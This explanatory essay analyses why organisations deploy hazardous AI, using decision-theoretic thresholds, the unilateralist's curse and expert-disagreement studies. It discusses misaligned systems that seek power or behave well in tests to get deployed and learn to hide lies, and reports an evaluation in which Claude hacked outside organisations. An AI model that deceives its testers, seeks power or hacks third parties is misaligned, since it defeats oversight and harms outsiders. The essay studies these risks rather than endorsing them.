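# Why decision-makers deploy hazardous AI systems: missing information or accepted risk

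## What it means to deploy a hazardous AI system knowingly

Employers, banks, hospitals, schools and many software developers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these systems carry a substantial risk of serious harm, such as the theft of customers' data or an unfair judgment about a defendant. Some researchers think that more capable systems could kill or permanently disempower everybody. Putting a system that carries such a risk into real use is a hazardous deployment, whether or not the people who decide on it know about the danger.

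Decision-makers may deploy a hazardous AI system because they believe the risk is smaller than the available evidence shows. Or they may estimate the risk about right and deploy the system anyway, because the gain is large or because most of the harm would fall on other people. Those who underestimate the risk may stop when they learn how large it is, but another expert warning won't stop those who have already accepted it unless the stakes also change.

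### Who decides, and about what

The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to put an AI system into use or to hold it back. For a new model, this is first its developer, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) or Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Other companies then decide whether to build the model into their business, public bodies decide whether to buy tools that rely on it, and a doctor or lawyer decides whether to trust it in a particular case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes responsibility as shared among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and gives this as one reason to doubt that existing liability law can cope. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers based on their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

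Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers a system deployed once it leaves the laboratory or test environment and gains real-world influence, even if that influence runs through people who follow its instructions. By this definition, a developer that lets a new model do its research has deployed it, even without releasing it to the public. Developers now treat this internal use as a separate decision. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

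Carlsmith also describes "unintentional deployment", where a system breaks out of its test environment and acts on the world without anyone launching it. Something close to this happened in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Nobody chose that, so it doesn't explain why people choose hazardous deployments, but decision-makers may know about it the next time they consider deploying a system.

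### Carlsmith's split: beliefs and stakes

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focuses on the danger of a system that seeks power in ways its makers did not intend. He supposes that a system will do this once deployed, calls such a system misaligned, and asks why anyone would deploy it.

His answer separates the probabilities that decision-makers assign to the system being aligned or misaligned from the gains and losses they attach to each possibility. They weight the gains and losses by the probabilities, add them up and compare the total with the alternatives, such as running more tests, retraining the system or scrapping the project.

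Beliefs about a system's safety can be wrong because nobody made much effort to gather evidence, because the tests were weak, or because the field had little experience with this kind of failure. An AI system may also behave well during testing in order to get deployed, a possibility peculiar to AI. Carlsmith lists many motives for deployment, including profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases, the momentum of scientific discovery and the need to keep up with a competitor. The motives against it include the risk that an unsafe product will fail commercially, legal and reputational damage, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for everyone else.

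Deploying an AI system brings some benefits even if the system is misaligned, so a decision-maker who knows about the misalignment may still see some advantage in deploying it. A company may profit from the system for years before anything goes wrong, or may expect the failures to be small enough to contain.

Carlsmith acknowledges that he treats the decision-makers as unified, and that real ones need not make an explicit calculation. Real developers are not unified. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These accusations differ, because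 only the first implies that executives understand the risk. Both are impressions of unnamed staff and don't establish what any executive believes.

### The deployment threshold

A little algebra turns Carlsmith's split into a number. Suppose that holding the system back leaves the decision-maker at zero. Let *B* be the gain if all goes well, *L* the net loss if the harm occurs, and *p* the probability of harm that the decision-maker believes. The expected value of deploying is then

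$$(1-p)B - pL$$

and deploying pays when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives $B > p(B+L)$, and so

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The right-hand side is the deployment threshold, the probability of harm above which this decision-maker would not deploy. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. The threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1% if the loss is ninety-nine times the gain.

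Medicine has long used a similar calculation. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating have equal expected utility. Doctors treat when the probability of disease is above their threshold, whereas deployers deploy when the probability of harm is below theirs, but the reasoning is otherwise the same. *How do physicians decide to treat* cautions that this weighing is often intuitive in everyday practice, and that the model only formalises it. The same caution applies to people who run AI companies, who don't usually state a threshold as a percentage. In an essay reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt to AI development on the grounds that authoritarian states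 must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He added, without giving a number, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The threshold can be surprisingly high even when decision-makers understand the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares never launching a superintelligent AI with launching it at once. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it if it works, because it would cure ageing. On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%. In the terms above, *B* is 1,360 years and *L* is 40. If the AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be one third.

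The 97% figure is the risk at which expected lifespan breaks even, which is not the same as a risk worth taking. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls this restriction very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Including those people in *L* makes the threshold far lower. Bostrom also goes on to consider launching later, instead of only now or never. When waiting makes the launch safer, a short delay is often better than either, and a yes-or-no threshold can't represent that.

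Another simplification is that *B* and *L* are utilities. People differ in how they value a large gain against a large loss, so two people who agree on every fact about a system could still have very different thresholds. In Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), economic growth from AI comes with a risk of extinction. Under a common assumption about preferences (logarithmic utility), people would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold economic gain, according to Stanford GSB, his business school. This result depends heavily on the assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the popular shorthand for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, finds that a social planner even somewhat more averse to risk has very little tolerance for extinction risk, however fast the growth.

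### Private loss and social loss

So far *L* has been the decision-maker's private loss. The social loss, which is the total harm to everyone, is often much larger. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Bias in the software hurts the defendants but hardly hurts the purchaser. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company whose use of AI exposes it to cyberattacks. When part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, the company deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and generally more.

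A company's possible loss from a very large harm is also capped, since it can't pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call an injurer in this position judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large firms, as well as individuals, can be judgment-proof. A firm worth ten billion dollars loses the same amount of money in a disaster costing twenty billion as in one costing two trillion.

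When the harm is extinction, the gap narrows because the decision-maker dies too, but it doesn't close. In the two-player race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader who fully accounts for its own ruin still deploys too early, because it ignores the follower's ruin, which a social planner would count. The gap is much larger when billions of bystanders take the place of a single follower.

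AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person with ordinary values who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. She cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career, which calling off the project would badly damage. Even if she cared exactly ten times as much, she would deploy at any risk below 1/11, or about 9%, so she deploys. She does so knowingly, even though she thinks it 99% likely that nothing terrible will happen, because deploying knowingly means going ahead with a roughly correct estimate of the risk, which may be small.

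### Decision-makers One and Two

Suppose a system's true risk of harm is 20%. The gain if all goes well is 10 and the social loss if the harm occurs is 90, in arbitrary units. The social threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, so nobody should deploy the system.

Decision-maker One would bear the whole loss of 90 but believes the risk is 2%. Decision-maker Two correctly believes the risk is 20% but would bear a loss of only 10.

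| | Probability of harm | Loss counted | Threshold | Expected value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 20% | 90 | 10% | 8 − 18 = −10 |
| Decision-maker One | 2% | 90 | 10% | 9.8 − 1.8 = +8 |
| Decision-maker Two | 20% | 10 | 50% | 8 − 2 = +6 |

One deploys the system by mistake, and Two deploys it knowingly. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell them apart, because a low *p* and a low *L* lead to the same action.

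When both are given the evidence, One's estimate rises from 2% to 20%, past the threshold of 10%, and One holds the system back. Two learns nothing new. If further tests then put the risk at 40%, deploying would bring society an expected loss of 30 but still bring Two an expected gain of 2. Better information does not stop Two from deploying if the risk is anywhere between 10% and 50%.

A bigger private loss would stop Two from deploying. At a risk of 20%, that loss has to exceed 40, because 10/(10 + 40) is 20%. If Two bore the full loss of 90, the private threshold would fall to the social one, whatever the risk. The Learned Hand formula, a rule of thumb in American negligence law, makes a similar comparison. As *Unsettled Law* (2024) states it, a party is liable if the burden of precaution is less than the likelihood of the harm times its magnitude. Here the precaution is not deploying,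 which gives up an expected gain of 8 and averts an expected harm of 18, so both decision-makers would be liable under the formula. The formula doesn't establish whether a court could make Two pay the 90.

### Four explanations and their remedies

Decision-maker One represents the explanation that people deploy hazardous systems because they do not know about the risk or do not believe it. If that is right, the remedy is better evidence and better communication of it, such as more safety testing and clearer warnings from people the decision-maker trusts.

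Decision-maker Two knows the risk and accepts it, so the deployment is a revealed preference (a ranking of outcomes inferred from what someone chooses rather than what they say). The remedy is to change the decision-maker's stakes or take away the choice. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the complaint that AI firms capture large private gains without bearing the full social costs. A tax could shift those costs back onto the firms. Liability also does this when a firm can pay. When it can't, compulsory insurance helps, because an insurer that prices the risk charges the firm for the expected loss in advance. A regulator can also block the deployment, as Amodei proposed for models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

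A third explanation is competitive pressure. The decision-maker would rather hold back but expects a rival to deploy anyway, so holding back would give up the gain and prevent little of the harm. Carlsmith includes the need to keep up among the stakes. Raising one company's costs only lets its rival take the market, so the remedy has to apply to all the competitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses one such remedy, controlling when developers within a country, or internationally, may build AI above a given level of capability.

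The remaining explanation is wilful ignorance, in which an organisation avoids available information because having it would make the preferred choice harder to justify. It looks like One's mistake, but sending another report won't correct it if the organisation has arranged not to read reports. A duty to investigate and outside investigators might help. In his essay, Amodei calls for both, through mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies.

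## The view that decision-makers do not know or believe the risk

Decision-maker One deployed a system with a 20% risk of harm because One believed the risk was 2%. If most hazardous deployments happen this way, better information would prevent most of them. Researchers in science communication have long debated a similar idea, the deficit model. According to this model, people resist scientific findings because they lack knowledge, so scientists should supply the facts, which will improve people's attitudes and behaviour and increase their trust in science. Sociologist Brian Wynne named the model in 1992, according to Real Good Center's *Why your science communication isn't landing*.

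The deficit model rests on the assumption that everyone who receives a fact will interpret it in the same way. But Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, found only a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and general attitudes towards science across 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. A correlation doesn't establish that teaching people the facts would change their attitudes. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, suggest that the deficit model persists partly because scientists' training leads them to expect the public to process information rationally.

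Some researchers now think criticism of the deficit model has gone too far. In their July 2026 commentary *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo point out that the weak correlation concerns textbook knowledge. They see substantial evidence that telling people about risks and benefits can change what they believe, even when communication is one-way. This distinction matters for AI because a chief executive could know everything in the textbooks and still not know how often a particular model breaks out of its test environment.

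Evidence can change the minds of even people who believe conspiracy theories, although many researchers had assumed that such beliefs were almost immune to it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on experiments in which a conversational AI substantially and durably reduced people's belief in a conspiracy by giving them evidence tailored to their own views. The method also works when people think the AI is a human. The result may not apply to the head of an AI company, who has much more money at stake in a belief than most conspiracy theorists do. Changing a decision-maker's belief also may not change the decision. One's threshold was 10%, so a warning that raised One's estimate from 2% to 6% would triple the estimate without changing the decision.

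### Four kinds of deficit

The deficit model is about laypeople who know less than the scientists addressing them. AI developers often know more about their systems than the people who warn them, so anyone who attributes hazardous deployments to ignorance has to explain how well-informed people come to underestimate a risk.

Sometimes nobody has good evidence about the risk. When a developer trains a model with abilities that no earlier model had, there is no record of how such models behave in use. This may not be an information deficit in the strict sense, which is a gap between what the available evidence shows about the risk and what the decision-maker believes. The decision-maker may already believe what the evidence supports, but the evidence is poor. In that case only research or experience will help, since another warning would add no information.

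In other cases the evidence exists but hasn't reached the person who decides. A safety team may find a fault that the board's summary omits, or a hospital may buy a tool without seeing the developer's test results. The deficit model fits these cases well, since telling the decision-maker may be enough to change the decision.

A decision-maker can also hear a warning and not believe it, perhaps because the person giving it has been wrong before or the argument has too many steps to be convincing. Repeating the warning does little, but a demonstration, or the same warning from someone the decision-maker trusts, may change their mind.

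The remaining gap in decision-makers' knowledge arises when a system behaves well in tests in order to get deployed, then behaves badly. A system with goals its makers didn't intend has a reason to do this, because deployment gives it more influence. The decision-maker sees good results and has no obvious reason to doubt them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an idea of how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that 20% of systems of a certain kind are unsafe, that a safe system passes the tests 98% of the time, and that an unsafe one passes only 8% of the time. The probability that a system is unsafe, given that it has passed, is then

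$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.08}{0.20 \times 0.08 + 0.80 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.016}{0.800} = 2\%$$

But if unsafe systems recognise the tests, they may pass 98% of the time too. In that case the probability is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.98}{0.20 \times 0.98 + 0.80 \times 0.98} = 20\%$$

which is what it was before anyone ran a test. A decision-maker who assumes the 8% when the truth is 98% makes exactly One's mistake, and does so after careful testing and correct arithmetic.

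Fixing the faults that tests reveal doesn't necessarily make a system safer. If developers penalise a system each time they catch it lying, it may learn to stop lying, or it may learn to tell only the lies they don't catch. Either way, it does better in the next round of tests. Developers also scrap or retrain systems that misbehave openly, so the systems they are tempted to deploy are the useful ones that have passed.

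### Why developers might not believe their own warnings

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, so they have at least heard of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence will kill everyone if anybody builds one. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they try to explain why people would build something that would kill them too.

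One explanation from game theory is that an engineer who expects a rival to destroy the world anyway barely changes the odds by joining in, and earns a very large salary by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this partly explains why people build hazardous AI. They quote Elon Musk, who said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they were coming whether or not he took part.

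But Yudkowsky and Soares think that cynics make too much of such motives. Inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake, without pressure from a rival. Thomas Midgley, for example, got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. AI researchers now often say that China will build it first if they don't, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, they didn't say this when OpenAI began. Somebody who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least have suggested a treaty. Katja Grace of AI Impacts similarly argues that the race itself rests on a misperception.

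Yudkowsky and Soares think optimism is a large part of why decision-makers underestimate the risk. Start-up founders tend to overestimate their chances, and people planning complex projects tend to underestimate the obstacles, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores the engineers' letters about the retaining walls, and puts the chance of running into obstacles at 20% at worst. They think an AI executive who puts the risk at 20% is giving a similar sort of number, one that people give when they can't deny the risk but don't want to worry anybody.

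People at AI companies may also have got used to the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that. A bridge engineer would find such a risk absurd, but AI researchers discuss numbers like these casually. Sociologists call a related drift within organisations the normalisation of deviance.

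By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 anaesthesia patients died, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, write that "the problem was not lack of information", because anaesthetists had studied safety extensively throughout. They had probably grown used to a rate that was excellent compared with the rest of medicine. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and deaths fell by a factor of a hundred. This is a problem for the simplest version of the ignorance view, because another report of the death rate would have changed nothing. The anaesthetists already knew the rate but didn't realise how much lower it could be.

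Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives don't fully believe what they say. A person's public words, private thoughts and gut expectations can differ. Around 2015, a talented founder could win attention and funding by calling AI a threat to the world, without picturing the death of anyone in particular. They cite a remark, made before OpenAI was founded, that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They don't think anyone says that while imagining their friends dead. Someone like this might say the risk is 20% but make decisions as if it were close to zero.

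All of this is guesswork about other people's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit, though they spoke to many of these people before the companies existed. The view is also hard to refute, because its proponents can call an executive who denies the danger deluded and say that one who admits it doesn't really believe it. Decision-maker Two, who believes the 20% and accepts it, might say the same things in public. The companies' conduct doesn't settle the matter either. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, infers from how fast AI companies are building that they think the risk is much lower than safety researchers do, but Two would build just as fast.

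### The most optimistic developer decides

Yudkowsky and Soares note that none of the people who thought in 2015 that controlling a superintelligence might be very difficult founded OpenAI. Its founders had convinced themselves that things would be fine. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained how this kind of selection can lead to a hazardous deployment even if nobody is reckless and nearly everybody judges the risk correctly.

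"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a group of agents, any of whom can take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everybody, but each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that it is, but it will still happen if one of them overestimates its value enough to take it. For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, introduced a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

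Let *q* be the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful step to be worth taking, and *N* the number of agents. If their errors are independent, all of them judge correctly with probability $(1-q)^N$, and so at least one goes ahead with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Suppose that 20 developers could each deploy an unsafe system, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one deploys it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, even though each developer is rarely wrong. Cutting each developer's chance of error to 1% lowers this to 18%. To get it below 5%, each developer would have to err less than about once in 390 cases.

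So better information helps, but it has to be very good and reach everyone. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate together, so they look for remedies that don't depend on agreement. An agent about to act alone could treat everyone else's restraint as evidence that it has overestimated the project's value, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below her own estimate because the winner has usually guessed too high. The agents could also vote. If all 20 developers abided by a majority, a mistaken deployment would require at least 11 of them to be wrong at once, which under the same assumptions happens about once in two billion cases.

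One objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that the unilateralist's curse would be real even if unilateral action had done more good than harm so far, because past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons.

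For AI, the weaker assumption is that developers make mistakes independently. Developers hire from one another, read the same research and run similar tests. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that at least one developer deploys by mistake would drop from 64% to 5%, but all 20 would then make the mistake together. The expected number of mistaken developers is one in both cases. A deceptive system that passes one company's tests can probably pass another's, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

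The curse also means that developers who deploy will tend to look overconfident even if the field as a whole judges risks well, because the cautious ones held back. So finding that one company badly underestimated a danger isn't good evidence that the others did.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

To find out more directly whether AI experts lack information, Severin Field surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), about a tenth of the 1,090 emailed. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

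The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. They also wanted more powerful AI sooner. The others, who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

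Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The share who had never heard of the term or had heard only the name was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

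Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, much of the disagreement exists because people haven't seen the evidence, and telling them about it could help.

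The survey is too weak to establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Even that may not be an effect of knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who work in the field will know its terms. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of instrumental convergence. And more than 40% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning.

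Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of whether information changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned of technological dangers and were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose passage described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not rule out chance, and all four passages had similar effects. This isn't strong evidence against the ignorance view, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. The survey also did not single out people with the authority to deploy AI systems.

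### Eight weeks of argument

Giving people much more information had hardly more effect. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community.

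For eight weeks the two sides read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both sides also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. These questions could usually be answered by 2030.

The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard caused their changes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that in an earlier, larger tournament, four months of discussion with incentives to share the best arguments did not materially change the forecasts of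 either the specialists or the superforecasters.

Opponents who work together sometimes change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported updating their beliefs somewhat, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The Institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, which may have made them less likely to change their minds.

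Each side knew the other's arguments and could summarise them well. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

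The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the period was extended to the next thousand years. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the median concerned participant saw 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe, given enough time. But someone who thinks the danger is centuries away has little reason to delay a product now.

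These results are much better explained by people disbelieving the arguments than by people not having heard them. The superforecasters had no AI product to launch and were still unconvinced after 80 hours. Disbelief therefore doesn't require a commercial motive, and an executive who says the risk is tiny may well be sincere.

To say that this executive lacks information, one needs to know what the available evidence shows. The two groups discussed the same evidence for eight weeks, and their risk estimates still ended more than 160 times apart. An executive who puts the risk of extinction at 1% is badly misinformed if the concerned group is right, but worries too much if the sceptics are. One reader, commenting on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues, argued that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with good predictive records. The ignorance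 view is easier to support for harms such as hacking and data theft, where investigators can count the incidents.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points. If the testers found no such abilities, the concerned group would worry less, but that makes sense only if systems don't hide what they can do during tests. The participants answered three years before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked outside organisations during evaluations, and some of them may think differently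 now.

Suppose, for illustration, that the participants' estimates were for a single deployment and that everyone had a deployment threshold of 10%. The median concerned participant would have held the system back both before and after the eight weeks, and the median sceptic would have deployed it both times. The exchange would therefore have changed neither decision, and the same is true for any threshold between 0.12% and 20%.

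## The view that decision-makers know the risk and accept it

Decision-maker Two correctly estimated the risk at 20% and deployed the system anyway, because most of the harm would fall on other people. People who think most hazardous deployments are like this often appeal to revealed preference. They argue that if a company's leaders say AI could kill everyone and keep building it, their choices show what they really want. Economists developed the idea to explain what shoppers buy, which is a much simpler kind of choice.

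### What a choice can reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson objected that utility, which earlier economists had understood as a feeling of pleasure, explained behaviour only in a circular way. A shopper buys tea instead of coffee because tea gives her more utility, and economists know it gives her more utility because she buys it. Samuelson proposed starting from the choice instead, so that a shopper who takes tea when she could have had coffee has revealed a preference for tea.

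This inference requires her choices to be consistent. The core idea, as Hands describes it in *The Road to Rationalization*, is that someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A isn't. Suppose a company releases a model instead of testing it for three more months. If it later faces exactly the same options and chooses the tests, no fixed ranking can explain both choices. Choices are also inconsistent if they form a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Afriat's theorem, the starting point of Demuynck and Hjertstrand's survey of the field, gives the conditions under which a set of choices is consistent with maximising utility.

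A single deployment can't fail this test because there is no other choice to compare it with. Repeated deployments are also hard to compare, because the model, the evidence and the competition have usually changed between them.

A bigger difficulty is that a shopper knows what she is getting. Hands sets aside choices under risk because they add layers of complexity, but every hazardous deployment is a choice of that kind. It depends on what the decision-maker believes as well as on what she values. Someone who deploys shows only that her estimate of the risk, *p*, is below her deployment threshold. With a gain of *B* and a loss of *L*, this means that

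$$\frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

She counts the loss as less than 49 times the gain if she believes the risk is 2%, but as less than four times the gain if she believes it is 20%. An observer who doesn't know her estimate can't tell which is true. Samuelson's approach was meant to avoid mental states, but anyone who applies it to AI companies has to infer what their leaders believe about the risk, usually from what those leaders say.

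### Grace's argument

In an August 2022 AI Impacts article, Katja Grace argued that people may deploy an AI system even if they know it could cause human extinction. According to Grace, even someone who strongly prefers that humanity survives may take the risk if the system benefits them, if the harm is uncertain or far off, and if they don't value humanity's survival radically more than their other interests.

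In her other example, a customer can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The customer believes that AI systems like this one have bad motives and that handing resources to them is gradually disempowering humanity. She cares about that, but her own case adds very little to the problem, so she uses the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

Suppose that a million people face the same choice, and that if all of them use the AI, each will eventually suffer harm worth $1 million. Each use then costs every person $1. A purely selfish client uses the AI because she saves $9,900 and loses $1, but if everyone does this, they are all far worse off. She would choose the human lawyer if she gave each stranger's loss more than about 1% of the weight of her own. Moderate concern for others could therefore be enough to change her choice, but only if she works out the total harm.

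Grace says that the researcher values the future of humanity less than ten times as much as her career, but the example works with a much higher figure. If the researcher would lose her whole career by calling off the project, a 1% risk to humanity is equally bad only when she values humanity's future at about 100 careers. If she would lose half her career, the figure is 50. Ten is the break-even point only if she would lose a tenth of her career, which is too small a loss to be the "huge hit" that Grace describes. Grace's conclusion still holds with the corrected figures, because someone who valued humanity's future at 40 careers would still deploy rather than lose half her career.

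Grace gives several reasons to expect that some decision-makers will knowingly accept the risk. In many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that cause it, and people usually care less about future strangers than about themselves now. Many people say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. Grace also imagines an AI that mines coal aggressively, which would benefit the mining company until the AI had enough resources and control to mine destructively.

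### What people's saving shows

Some people cite household spending as evidence of these priorities. Most people spend most of their income on themselves and their children and leave only a small share for charity or later generations. If parents cared far more about humanity's future than about themselves, they would presumably give most of their income to their descendants or to humanity as a whole. On this argument, people alive today would accept some risk to humanity's future in exchange for the benefits of faster AI development, unless they thought extinction was likely.

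The standard reply is that savers don't expect to affect whether humanity survives. Suppose that saving $10,000 would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Someone who spends the money instead shows only that she values humanity's survival at less than $10 quadrillion. How much people save also depends on what they can afford and on habit. Many households have little left after paying the rent, and many people save whatever share their pension scheme suggests. If living standards grow by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times richer, so someone who expects that growth may see little point in saving for them.

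The head of an AI company may have far more influence over humanity's survival than a saver has, so saving rates are a poor guide to what she would do. Those who give this reply also predict that voters would refuse to trade a significantly higher risk of extinction for a few extra years of life, though nobody has held such a vote.

### How much risk Jones's model accepts

Grace's characters make everyone else worse off, but a person who cares about everyone could also accept a risk of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the working paper behind Jones's later article, describes a planner who adds up everybody's well-being and decides how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

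Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, which is roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing all future years therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10%, so the planner keeps using it. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and a year of life is worth more. The planner stops when

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

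where *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, $c^*$ is consumption at the stopping point, *g* is growth and *δ* is the annual risk. Here the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses the utility function

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

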